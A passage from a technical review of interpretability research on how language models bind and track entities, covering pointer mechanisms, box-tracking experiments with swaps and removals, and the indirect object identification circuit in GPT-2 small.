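- *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no loss in the middle when Claude had to look up facts by drug, target and assay, even with 97.5% of the context window full. Each question identified exactly one fact, which would suit a lexical pointer, but the experiment did not examine the model's internals.
- *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a maths problem in the middle of 8,000 tokens of other text. A second copy at the end brought all nine models to within four percentage points of their accuracy for a problem at the end. A second copy in the middle raised Kimi K2.5 from 40% to 92% but left a Qwen model at 4%.

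The results with maths problems show that a problem's location can make a model fail even when it is able to solve the problem. But the models had to find a whole problem rather than the partner of a name, so the cause may have nothing to do with binding.

A rival explanation is that the U-shape comes from training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on two memory tasks. One required recall from the whole input, and the other mainly from its most recent part. Together, the two demands produced the U-shape. The advantage for early items came from the demand for uniform recall and from attention sinks, early tokens that attract much of the attention whatever they contain.

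Training can also weaken the effect. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on long texts. At first, the model had trouble with facts 30% to 80% of the way through the input, but the problem shrank as training continued. These findings are compatible with a shift between pointers, since training could make one of them more precise. To test this, researchers would have to measure the three pointers and the model's errors on the same long texts.

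The filler sentences also leave out much of what makes real text difficult. They contain no people or objects that could compete with those in the list, and no entity occurs in more than one group, so a lexical pointer never matches two groups with the same name. In the longer stories that Dai and colleagues studied, a name alone would not identify which of an entity's several attributes is needed.

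### How the mix depends on the model's design

All nine models in these experiments use rotary position embeddings in every layer. Enouen and Galhotra repeated the 20-group test on 22 models, covering all 29 combinations of task and question type. Thirteen use the same rotary embeddings in every layer. The other nine are hybrids, which vary the position information from layer to layer. In some hybrids, most layers use rotary embeddings and the rest have no position information.

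The table gives the share of answers that followed each pointer in six of the models.

| Model | Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | rotary | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2 2B | rotary | 26.2% | 16.9% | 23.6% | 31.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | rotary | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% | 27.4% | 8.0% |
| Command R7B | hybrid | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
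| Gemma-4 31B | hybrid | 21.2% | 26.9% | 29.3% | 15.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-4 2B | hybrid | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 3.0% |

The positional pointer had the largest share of the three in every rotary model and in none of the hybrids. But the gap between the two groups is small, as Llama-3.1 8B and Command R7B show, and it disappears on some individual tasks. In nine of the thirteen rotary models, the lexical and reflexive pointers together had a larger share than the positional one. The table probably understates the influence of position, though, because it counts the positional pointer's near misses as "other answer".

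These models also differ in size and training data, so for a cleaner comparison Enouen and Galhotra used three 665-million-parameter models that differed only in how they handle attention and position. On the box task, the positional share was 17.6% in the standard rotary model. It was 19.4% when half of the layers could attend to only the last 128 tokens, and 10.0% when the remaining layers also lost their rotary embeddings. The lexical share rose from 56.6% in the standard model to 68.6% in the last one.

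The codes for order also deteriorated. A linear classifier could read an item's place in the list from the standard model's activations with 94.8% accuracy, but with only 82.7% accuracy from those of the model without rotary embeddings in its long-range layers. It could read the name of the paired object with about 99% accuracy in both. This suggests that the second model relies more on names because its information about order is less precise, but the experiment did not test whether repairing the order codes would reverse the shift.

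Models that rely more on names should have trouble when names are similar. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, labelled each number with four hyphenated words, and asked models for one of the numbers. The models had all trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Model | Labels share no words | Labels share two words | Several labels queried at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotary in every layer | 97.0% | 84.6% | 35.0% |
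| half the layers short-range | 92.6% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| also no rotary in long-range layers | 88.2% | 57.4% | 85.7% |

The model that relies most on names was by far the best at retrieving several numbers at once but the worst at choosing between similar labels. In a version trained on longer texts, 82% to 94% of errors were numbers that belonged to another label.

However, the choice of pointer can't explain the whole difference. The model with short-range layers also did worse than the standard one on similar labels, even though it relied on position at least as much. When the longer-trained version of this model made errors, about half of them contained none of the four numbers and were mostly repetitive text.

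Enouen and Galhotra also tested three models that replace most attention layers with other ways of carrying information forward. In two of them, RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B, nearly half of the answers followed none of the three pointers. These answers could be near misses by a very imprecise positional pointer, or the models could retrieve bound entities in another way.

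## How the pointer copes when the contents change

In almost every experiment so far, the model read a description of who had what and then answered a question about it, with no changes in between. Kim and Schuster's original box test also contains operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them. A model that answers from the opening description alone will often be wrong on this test.

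Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the items in Box R and Box S. The right answer to "Which item does Box R contain?" is now "sock". A model could update its record of all the boxes when it reads the instruction, then look up Box R when asked. Or it could keep the original record and, when asked, redirect the pointer for Box R from the first entity group to the second.

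Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, call rewriting a "global state update" and redirecting "retrieval conditioned rebinding". They describe redirecting as a small change to the binding ID. If the text swaps the contents of boxes i and j, then

ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other box

For a question about box k, the model looks for the object whose ID is ρ(k). In the example, Box R has ID 0, ρ(0) is 1, and the object with ID 1 is the sock.

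Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, which limits where a rewritten record could be. The word "rabbit" comes before the instruction, so its vectors can't change when the model processes the swap. The model would have to store the new contents at a later token, such as the full stop after the instruction or the last word of the text.

### Probes for one box and for all boxes

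In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues looked for such a record in texts with seven boxes and up to twelve operations. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the residual stream at the final "the". One set had to predict which box, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. Another only had to predict whether each object was in the queried box.

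In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all boxes scored below 0.3 (guessing gives about 0.12), while those for the queried box reached about 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5). Both figures count only objects that the text mentions. Other probes identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the last token holds some information about the whole text, but that information isn't organized by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

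The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would also score well. At the last token, probes with 89% accuracy found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were really in it. At the box numbers in the operations, similar probes found only 29% of the objects, and 13% of their positive predictions were right. The model therefore seems to assemble the queried box's contents at the last token. However, Tang and colleagues tested the earlier tokens only in the last layer, and a record that the model uses in its middle layers could have weakened by then.

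A linear probe could also miss a record that the model stores in a more complicated form. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) tested several decoders on Qwen2.5-7B's activations as it processed stories about people carrying objects from room to room. A linear probe on the activation at the end of each sentence identified 42.0% of object locations correctly. A small neural network reached only 46.2%, even though it could first predict where each person was and who held what. When the decoder also carried its own estimates forward from sentence to sentence, accuracy rose to 98.1%. The activations clearly show what has just happened, but this last decoder combines the events itself, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model does so.

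Tang and colleagues found that the queried box's contents before the final operation were readable in about the same layers as its final contents. If the model applied the operations in order at the last token, one layer after another, the earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers. The result therefore suggests that the model combines the relevant sentences in parallel at the last token.

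Transformers can learn to combine changes step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned models to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Some models learned a procedure resembling an associative scan, which merges neighbouring rearrangements and then merges the results. Tang and colleagues suspect that ordinary language models don't do this on the box task because the operations name the objects, so a model can copy the answer from the text.

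Another limitation is that the models performed badly. With one operation on the queried box, CodeLlama-13B named its exact contents in only 5.1% of cases, or 12.6% when boxes that ended up empty are excluded. Llama-3.1-70B reached 28.8% from the bare text but 91.3% after instructions and two worked examples. The probes used the bare text, so they don't show whether the larger model keeps a better record when given the instructions and examples.

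### Adding an object

If Box 1 holds a peach, then after "Put the watch into Box 1" it holds two objects, and the model has to find both. Tang and colleagues traced the circuit for each object separately in CodeLlama-13B, and both times found the four groups of attention heads known from Llama-7B.

| Group | Heads for the described object | Heads for the added object | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
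| A, fetch the object | 45 | 37 | considerable |
| B, pass its position to group A | 26 | 20 | considerable |
| C, pass its position to group B | 25 | 40 | small |
| D, read the clause or sentence | 10 | 21 | small |

Different heads can still perform the same function. To test this, the researchers replaced one group of heads in each circuit with its counterpart from the other circuit. Group D was the easiest to exchange, although its two versions shared few heads. Both versions seem to link an object to the box number in the same sentence.

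The researchers then tested whether the two circuits encode position in the same way. In one text, the apple is in Box 1 and the jade is in Box 2, and later sentences put a map into Box 3 and a photo into Box 1. The right answers for Box 1 are "apple" and "photo". A second text arranges other objects so that the right answers are the second object described and the first one added. Copying the last token's state from the second text into the first at the middle layers led the model to answer "jade" and "map", the objects in those positions in the first text.

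A few directions in the residual stream were enough for this effect. Directions chosen to produce "jade" worked equally well for "map", and vice versa, so the two circuits share a subspace for position. Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. But all the texts open with seven descriptions, so the test can't show whether the model restarts its count for added objects or continues the count from the description.

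The model therefore doesn't need to rewrite anything to add an object, because the new sentence creates another entity group that the same kind of pointer can find. Combining the two groups is harder. CodeLlama-13B's first word was one of the right objects in 91% of cases, but it listed both in only about 19%. It usually named only the described object or only the added one.

### Removing an object

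A pointer can't express a removal, because the removed object is still in the text and the model must avoid naming it. Tang and colleagues compared each object's logit (its score before the softmax) with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". In CodeLlama-13B, the sentence raised most objects' logits but raised the removed object's least, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though less, when the question was about a different box. Most of the other models they tested showed the same tendency.

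This suggests that the model suppresses the object everywhere, not just in one box. That works in the usual version of the task because each object is in only one box.

To find the source of the suppression, the researchers trained probes to classify each object-box pair as absent, present or removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes detected the removal at both "jar" and "2", more accurately at "2". The researchers then erased this information by deleting the part of the activation that the probe uses, one token and one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again while still naming the box's other objects. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect, even across many layers.

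The model therefore has information about which box lost the jar, but relies on a tag at "jar" that applies to every box. Bogdan and Lindsey found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. The information at the box number also fades as more operations follow, while the tag at the object stays readable. Like the inhibition signal in GPT-2 small, the tag suppresses a word.

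With "put", the box number matters more. Erasing the information that the added object is present worked best at the box number token, where it made the model drop the added object and keep the original ones. Erasing it at the object token often made the model drop the original objects too. About 80% of the resulting errors were objects next to the right one in the list, as if the model were still using a slightly imprecise positional pointer. For "move", the model combines the two operations, putting a removal tag on the object and a mark at the box it enters.

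How later heads use the removal tag is unknown. To test whether the tag works by position, Tang and colleagues transplanted the whole "remove" sentence from a text in which it referred to an object in a different position. The model's answer changed as expected in at most about 15% of cases, so position is probably not the main signal.

### Failures that the tag predicts

A tag that ignores the box should cause errors when an object's name is not enough to identify what has left which box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations:

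| Situation | Wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

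The two-pill case is the fairest test. A reader told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain one could reasonably conclude that the hat is gone. The pills involve no such ambiguity, yet CodeLlama-13B left out the remaining pill more than half the time.

The account does not fully explain the third case. Llama-3.1-70B almost never lost track of a peach that had been returned, which would be surprising if its tag simply suppressed the word. The larger model must be able to override the tag when a later sentence reintroduces the object.

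To repair the errors, the researchers took the texts where the model had failed and erased the tag at the object in the "remove" sentence. The table gives the results for the best single layer. The object often reappeared, which is good evidence that the tag had caused the error. It reappeared less often in CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model must also put the two operations in the right order. The 50% for Llama-3.1-70B is based on only a handful of failures. To use this method as a practical fix, someone would have to know which removals should not count, because erasing the tag after a genuine removal brings back an object that should be gone.

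### A circuit for swaps

"Put" and "remove" instructions name the object they act on, but a swap instruction names only boxes, so the model has to work out which object the question is about. Oh and Demberg studied swaps in Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three boxes and a single swap.

The researchers first used interchange interventions at single tokens to trace information through Gemma-2-9B. Information about the two swapped boxes became important after the swap instruction and moved from there to the colon after "Answer". Information about the object moved more directly, from its original place in the description to the colon in later layers. If the model had built a new record after the swap, the object's name should have passed through that record.

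A related test compared two places where the model might store the result. Transplanting the state at the full stop after the swap mainly affected questions about one of the boxes, which is evidence against a complete record at that token. Transplanting the state at the colon had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about. This finding is less informative, because the model must bring the answer to the colon wherever it stores the result. The same pattern appeared with five boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

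Path patching then traced the answer back through several groups of heads. Information about the swap from one head changes where the "position updater" heads (group C) read. The "dereferencer" heads (group B) use the updated position, and their output changes the queries of the "answer retriever" heads (group A). Oh and Demberg reused the group letters from the Llama-7B circuit but selected the heads separately for this task.

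| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Accuracy, random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

An answer counted as correct if the right object scored higher than the other candidates, so guessing among the three objects gives an accuracy of 0.33. The circuit in Gemma-2-9B usually picks the right object, but its average margin over the other candidates is 2.76 logits, compared with 8.87 in the full model.

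To find the heads that determine which position the model reads from, the researchers transplanted only attention weights from a run on another text into a run on the original. In the original text, the answer is "sock", the second object. In the other text, Box S comes first and contains an egg, and Box R contains a tree. After the swap, the answer for Box R is "egg", the first object. If a group of heads determines the position, its transplanted weights should make the original run read the first object, "rabbit".

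With group B's weights, the logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control that used a second text with new objects but the same places, the logit of "egg" rose by only 0.26. Group A had a smaller effect, raising the logit of "rabbit" by 2.17.

The control is weaker than it seems because attention weights determine only where a head reads. The values still come from the original text, which contains no egg, so the transplant could hardly have carried that word whatever the heads do. The evidence is the rise of 6.79, which shows that where group B reads has a large effect on the answer. In the other three models, group A's weights did raise the logit of "egg". Oh and Demberg take this as a sign that group A retrieves the object, but it is hard to see how weights alone could introduce a word that the text lacks.

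### Shifting the binding ID in queries and keys

The next experiment changed the code that group B is supposed to match. To estimate the difference between two binding IDs, Oh and Demberg averaged over 100 prompts with random words, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done. They did this separately for each head, for the queries at the colon and for the keys at the boxes and objects in the description. Then they added the differences to the queries, the keys or both, and observed where the heads read. In the rabbit and sock example, matching by ID leads to these predictions:

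| Shift | ID in the query | ID in the key at "rabbit" | ID in the key at "sock" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 | sock |
| query | 0 | 0 | 1 | rabbit |
| keys | 1 | 1 | 0 | rabbit |
| both | 0 | 1 | 0 | sock |

As with Feng and Steinhardt's double swap, the most demanding prediction is that the two shifts cancel.

The attention rows below show the change in the logarithm of the ratio of the heads' attention to the new group to their attention to the original one. The answer rows show the change in the new object's logit minus the original object's. The random control adds a vector of matched length in a random direction.

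| Model | Measure | Random | Query shift | Key shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | attention | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| | answer | 0.48 | 4.25 | 3.51 | 1.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | attention | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| | answer | −0.69 | 0.41 | 0.10 | −0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | attention | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| | answer | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | attention | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
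| | answer | 1.02 | 0.83 | 2.92 | 1.05 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as predicted. A change of 2.66 means the ratio grew about fourteenfold, and a change of 2.08 means it grew eightfold. With both shifts, attention returned almost to where it had been and differed little from the random control. The answer didn't return completely, since the new object still gained 1.57 logits, compared with 0.48 in the control. The redirection was also partial. The group with the most attention changed as expected in 47% of cases after the query shift and 31% after the key shift, compared with 6% in the control.

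Shifting the keys at boxes and objects separately shows which tokens matter for the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting only the boxes' keys changed attention by 1.92 but the answer by 0.04, while shifting only the objects' keys changed the answer by 4.35. The heads apparently match IDs at both kinds of token but get useful content only from the objects, so attention can change with little effect on the answer.

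In Gemma-3-12B, the attention figures have the expected signs but are very small. After the query shift, the most-attended group changed as expected in 4% of cases, compared with 8% in the random control. These results are at best weak support for the same mechanism.

The two Llama models don't fit the prediction. The query shift moved attention no further toward the new group than the random vector did, and in Llama-3.2-3B it moved attention slightly away. The key shift had a clear effect, and the double shift didn't cancel it. Llama-3.2-3B's low accuracy doesn't explain this, because the results were almost the same for the questions it answered correctly. Oh and Demberg conclude that binding information in the Llama models is mainly in the keys.

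### Whether the signal is in the query

In the Llama results, the heads' queries must help determine which object they read. The keys at "rabbit" and "sock" are fixed before the model reads the swap or the question, so they are the same whichever box the question is about. If a head reads "sock" for one question and "rabbit" for another, the difference must come from its query.

Trying to change that query by adding an average difference failed in the Llama models. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that these models' queries may encode the place in a form that simple addition doesn't capture. The queries may also contain the box's name, which averaging over random names removes. The key shift would still work to some extent if the match depended partly on the ID.

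Llama-3.1-8B's answers suggest that its query shift had some effect. On its own, the shift did no more than the random vector. But when the researchers added it to the key shift, the new object's gain fell from 2.92 to 1.05, about the level of the control. If the query shift had no bearing on the match, the gain would have stayed near 2.92. Llama-3.2-3B shows no comparable drop.

It is therefore reasonable to call the signal query-side in all four models, in the sense that the query must determine which stored item the heads read. But there is good evidence only in Gemma-2-9B that the query does this with a binding ID that researchers can change by adding a vector.

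### Signs of a running record

Redirecting the pointer fits these results better than rewriting the contents of every box, but one experiment suggests that models also summarise changes as they read. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave Gemma-4-26b texts in which two swaps moved objects between named locations. They paired each text with another that had a different first swap but an identically worded second swap, so the objects ended up in different places.

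The researchers transplanted the residual stream from another text at the tokens of the second swap, from layer 8 upward. This should have made no difference if those tokens described only the second swap, but the model gave the other text's locations in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the number of objects and the type of change. In a control that wrote the model's own activations back, the share was 13% to 39%, because the model sometimes makes the same error unaided. The gap was widest with three objects and a different first swap (56% against 16%), and much smaller with four objects and a first swap that changed nothing (47% against 39%).

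After the transplant, the model still identified the first swap correctly in every case, so the intervention had not overwritten the information about that sentence. The tokens of the second swap must contain some information about the combined result of both swaps.

That may not be a complete record of what is where, because the model could combine the two swaps into one rule, like the mapping ρ, and apply it once the question arrives. The tokens of the second swap also hold only part of the information, since transplanting the activations for the entire history changed 65% to 92% of the answers. The two studies are compatible because most of Oh and Demberg's experiments used a single swap, which leaves nothing to combine.

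A model can also bypass its internal record by reasoning in writing. Dai and Fan took cases where the transplant had changed Gemma-4-26b's immediate answer and let the model reason before answering. It went through the swaps again in order and placed the object correctly in 38 of the 39 cases.

### Old contents compete with new ones

If a model keeps the original record, it can still retrieve outdated contents. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how well models report a variable's current value after a text has changed it repeatedly. In one test, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were earlier values of the right variable. The model was almost perfect on texts of the same length without the repeated updates.

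The softmax partly explains why more updates cause more errors. If attention scores stay the same, every additional old value takes some attention away from the current one. If the current value scores 2 points higher than each old value, its share of attention is e²/(e² + k), where k is the number of old values. That is 88% with one old value, 48% with eight and 10% with 64.

When a model gives an outdated answer, it still represents the current value internally. In a set of dialogues about preferences, a probe at the answer token gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, even when the model had named an old value. With shuffled labels, the figures were 3.2% to 6.4%.

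Guo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the keys. For 120 failures of Qwen2.5-7B, they built similar prompts without competing values, which the model answered correctly. They then measured how far the current value led the old one in each run. Replacing the old values' keys in the failed runs with the corresponding keys from the successful runs closed 49.2% of the gap in this lead. Replacing the current value's keys in the same way made the failures worse. The problem was therefore that the old values' keys still matched the query too well, not that the current value's keys were faulty.

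The researchers corrected most of these errors by changing attention scores directly. In selected heads, they raised the current value's scores and lowered those of the old values, by an amount adapted to each prompt. This corrected 395 of 467 outdated answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 678 of 711 in Qwen2.5-3B, and hardly affected answers that were already right. Using the same adjustment for every prompt corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. The adaptive method needs a program to find the current value first, and repeating that value before the question worked better in all three Qwen models and Mistral-7B.

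Larger models tolerate more updates but can still lose track. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked for the current contents of a slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's errors were responses that hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the text stated the final contents directly.

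## Comparison with the inhibition signal in indirect object identification

The removal tag keeps a model from naming an object that the text has mentioned. Wang and colleagues had already described a signal with a similar effect in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with about 100 million parameters. They tested the model on indirect object identification, using many prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject (here "John") in 99.3% of cases, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all cases.

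Like the pointer in the box task, the inhibition signal marks a position in the text and changes where later heads attend, but it directs their attention away from that position.

### From the second "John" to the last word

The circuit contains 26 attention heads, and four kinds of them matter here. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both kinds record where the name appeared earlier. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") work at the last word, "to". They give about half of their attention to the second "John" and copy the record from there. The name mover heads, also at the last word, use this record in their queries. They attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy the name they attend to.

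| Step | GPT-2 small, names | Llama-7B, boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earlier mention of a repeated token | duplicate token and induction heads | Position Detectors |
| Bring its place to the last token | S-inhibition heads | Position Transmitters |
| Use the place to direct attention, then copy a word | name mover heads | Value Fetchers |
| Word copied | the name at the other place | the object in the marked clause |

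The box task requires more of the first step, because the network has to get from the letter W to a different word, "leaf", and so needs matching codes at both. In GPT-2 small, the signal marks the earlier "John" itself, so the network doesn't have to link one word to another.

### Separating the position signal from the token signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers' attention away from the word "John" or from the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate the two signals, they copied the heads' output from runs on altered sentences into the run on the original sentence.

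In the original sentence, John is the giver, and his repeated name comes second in the opening pair. If the altered sentence begins "When John and Mary" and John is still the giver, the repeated name is the same but now comes first. If Mary is the giver instead, the repeated name is still second, but it is now Mary. Sentences about two unrelated people keep the position and use a name unrelated to the original. The table gives the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one.

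| Name in the copied signal | Original place | Other place |
|---|---|---|
| original repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing only the place reverses the model's preference. Changing only the name, even to the wrong one, leaves the right answer ahead. The results are close to a simple sum:

lead ≈ 2.31·S_pos + 0.99·S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other position. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal. The average error is 7% of the original lead.

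The researchers then made the same kind of swap at the earlier duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the position caused at least 88% of the drop they had seen at the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping their positions caused less than 8%. The position signal therefore comes from these earlier heads. The token signal probably has another source, most likely the second "John" itself, since the S-inhibition heads read directly from it.

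### Do the two circuits share a design?

The argument for a common design is that, in both circuits, the signal reaches the last token by value composition, acts through a later head's query, and carries more information about position than about identity.

The evidence supports the claim about value composition well. The S-inhibition heads carry information about the first "John" without attending to it, so other heads must have written that information at the second "John". When Wang and colleagues separately patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values, the values had the largest effect and the queries had no significant effect. A few heads also acted through the keys, perhaps by strengthening the position signal. Prakash and colleagues likewise found that the Position Detectors in Llama-7B affect the values of the Position Transmitters.

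The evidence for the claim about queries is stronger in GPT-2 small than in Llama-7B. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output only in the input to the name movers' queries, and found that the name movers' attention to the first "John" rose and their attention to "Mary" fell. The corresponding experiment in Llama-7B measured only the probability of the correct word. Wang and colleagues did not patch the name movers' keys, but the keys at "Mary" and the first "John" are fixed before either name recurs, so they can't encode which one will.

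Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the same connection in the model's weights. They split the matrix that determines what each head writes into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. In one S-inhibition head, one component's match with what a name mover's queries and keys read was five standard deviations above the average for the other 63. In another S-inhibition head, they replaced the entire output with a multiple of one such direction. Multiples of one sign turned the name mover away from the first name, and multiples of the other sign turned it away from the second. The inserted vector came from the weights, not from any text, so it contained no name, and information about position was enough to redirect attention.

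*Talking Heads* also addresses a warning from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which showed that patching a few directions can produce an effect the model doesn't normally rely on. When Merullo and colleagues swapped their directions between nearly identical sentences, the model's preference for the correct name shrank by 97.5% on average, but its answer changed in only 35% of cases. The directions account for most of this preference, but swapping them often leaves the model with almost no preference instead of reversing it.

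The claim about position needs more qualification. In GPT-2 small, the position signal has a weight of 2.31 and the token signal, which carries the name, has a weight of 0.99. In Llama-7B, about 70% of the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters carry position information. The weights measure the size of an effect and the percentage counts heads, so they can't show which circuit depends more on position. Neither kind of signal is purely positional. The token signal helps the model avoid a name, just as the lexical pointer helps it retrieve an item from a longer list.

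Even in GPT-2 small, the two signals don't divide neatly between heads. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tried every way of assigning them to the four S-inhibition heads. The best fit assigned the place signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 (the numbers give the layer and the head) and the name signal to 8.10. Yet Merullo and colleagues found a direction that controls place in head 8.10. *MIB* got better results when it assigned each signal to directions within the heads instead of whole heads. The best of these results still had a mean squared error of just over 2, so predictions of the lead were typically off by about 1.5 logits.

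*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examines the match between query and key more directly, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The features in the name movers' queries seemed to concern only position. Those in the keys concerned position, or position combined with a name, and those in the values mostly concerned names. This pattern resembles the arrangement of pointer, address and payload in a lookback, although the study describes it as a hint rather than an established mechanism.

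### What "place" means in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. The signal doesn't depend on distance from the start of the text, since a longer opening left the lead almost unchanged (3.57 logits, compared with 3.56).

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a different conclusion. Three features in layer 5 had a clear effect on the lead, and all three responded to a repeated name that had earlier appeared next to "and". This suggested that the signal encodes whether that earlier appearance came before or after "and".

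To test this without relying on the autoencoders, the researchers replaced the output of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from other sentences. The first set of sentences had different names, a new opening and extra words between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Output from these sentences preserved 93% of the lead, measured against setting the output to zero. Output from a second set, which differed from the original sentences only in using "alongside" instead of "and", preserved 43%.

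The first result rules out distance as the main code, because the added words changed the distance. The second counts against a general code for "first name" or "second name", which would survive a change of conjunction. The conjunction probably matters because the induction heads read the word after the earlier mention, and that word is "and" only if the repeated name came first. Since 43% of the lead remained, some information about order probably reaches the last word in another way.

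The inhibition signal and the pointer in the box task both encode position, but the pointer has to distinguish seven clauses of the same form. GPT-2 small can identify the indirect object using a cue that has only two values and depends on a particular word. In Llama2-7B, the pointer's code for order also persisted through a long stretch of filler text.

Some of the resemblance between the circuits may also come from the method. Prakash and colleagues adapted their search from the one used on GPT-2 small. Both searches start at the output, work backwards through attention heads and leave the MLPs running, so both tend to yield a chain of heads that pass information along. But the method doesn't force this result. Other researchers who traced how GPT-2 Medium completes a range of years, such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17", found a circuit that relies mainly on MLPs.

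### Selecting one place or avoiding one

A pointer in the box task raises the score of the right item, while the inhibition signal lowers the score of a wrong one. With two candidates, equal changes in score produce the same attention either way. Suppose both scores start at 0. If the right name gets +4, its share of attention is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 98%. If the wrong name gets −4 instead, the right name's share is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), which is the same number, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

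With n candidates and a signal of strength s, the right one receives

- selecting it: eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)
- avoiding one wrong candidate: 1 / (n − 1 + e⁻ˢ)

| Candidates | +4 on the right one | −4 on one wrong one | −4 on every wrong one | −4 divided among the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 96% | 50% | 96% | 79% |
| 7 | 90% | 17% | 90% | 25% |

With seven boxes, selecting the right object gives it 90% of the attention. Avoiding one box leaves about 17% for each of the other six, and even a score of minus infinity wouldn't raise that above 17%. Avoidance can match selection only if it marks all six wrong boxes at full strength, which is difficult for a single head because its attention weights sum to one. If the head's effect is proportional to its attention, and it attends equally to all six, each receives a sixth of the signal, as in the last column.

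The equality at n = 2 also makes the name "inhibition" partly a choice of description. "Avoid the first name" and "choose the second name" are the same instruction when there are only two names, and the single direction in *Talking Heads* covers both, depending on its sign. It makes sense to speak of avoidance because the information comes from earlier heads that find the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and nothing in that step identifies "Mary".

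### When both names are repeated

A rule of avoiding every repeated name should fail when the text repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original text. When the inserted sentence was about John instead and the text was equally long, the error rate was 0.4%. Avoiding repeated names explains the increase in errors, but not why the model was still right more than three-quarters of the time.

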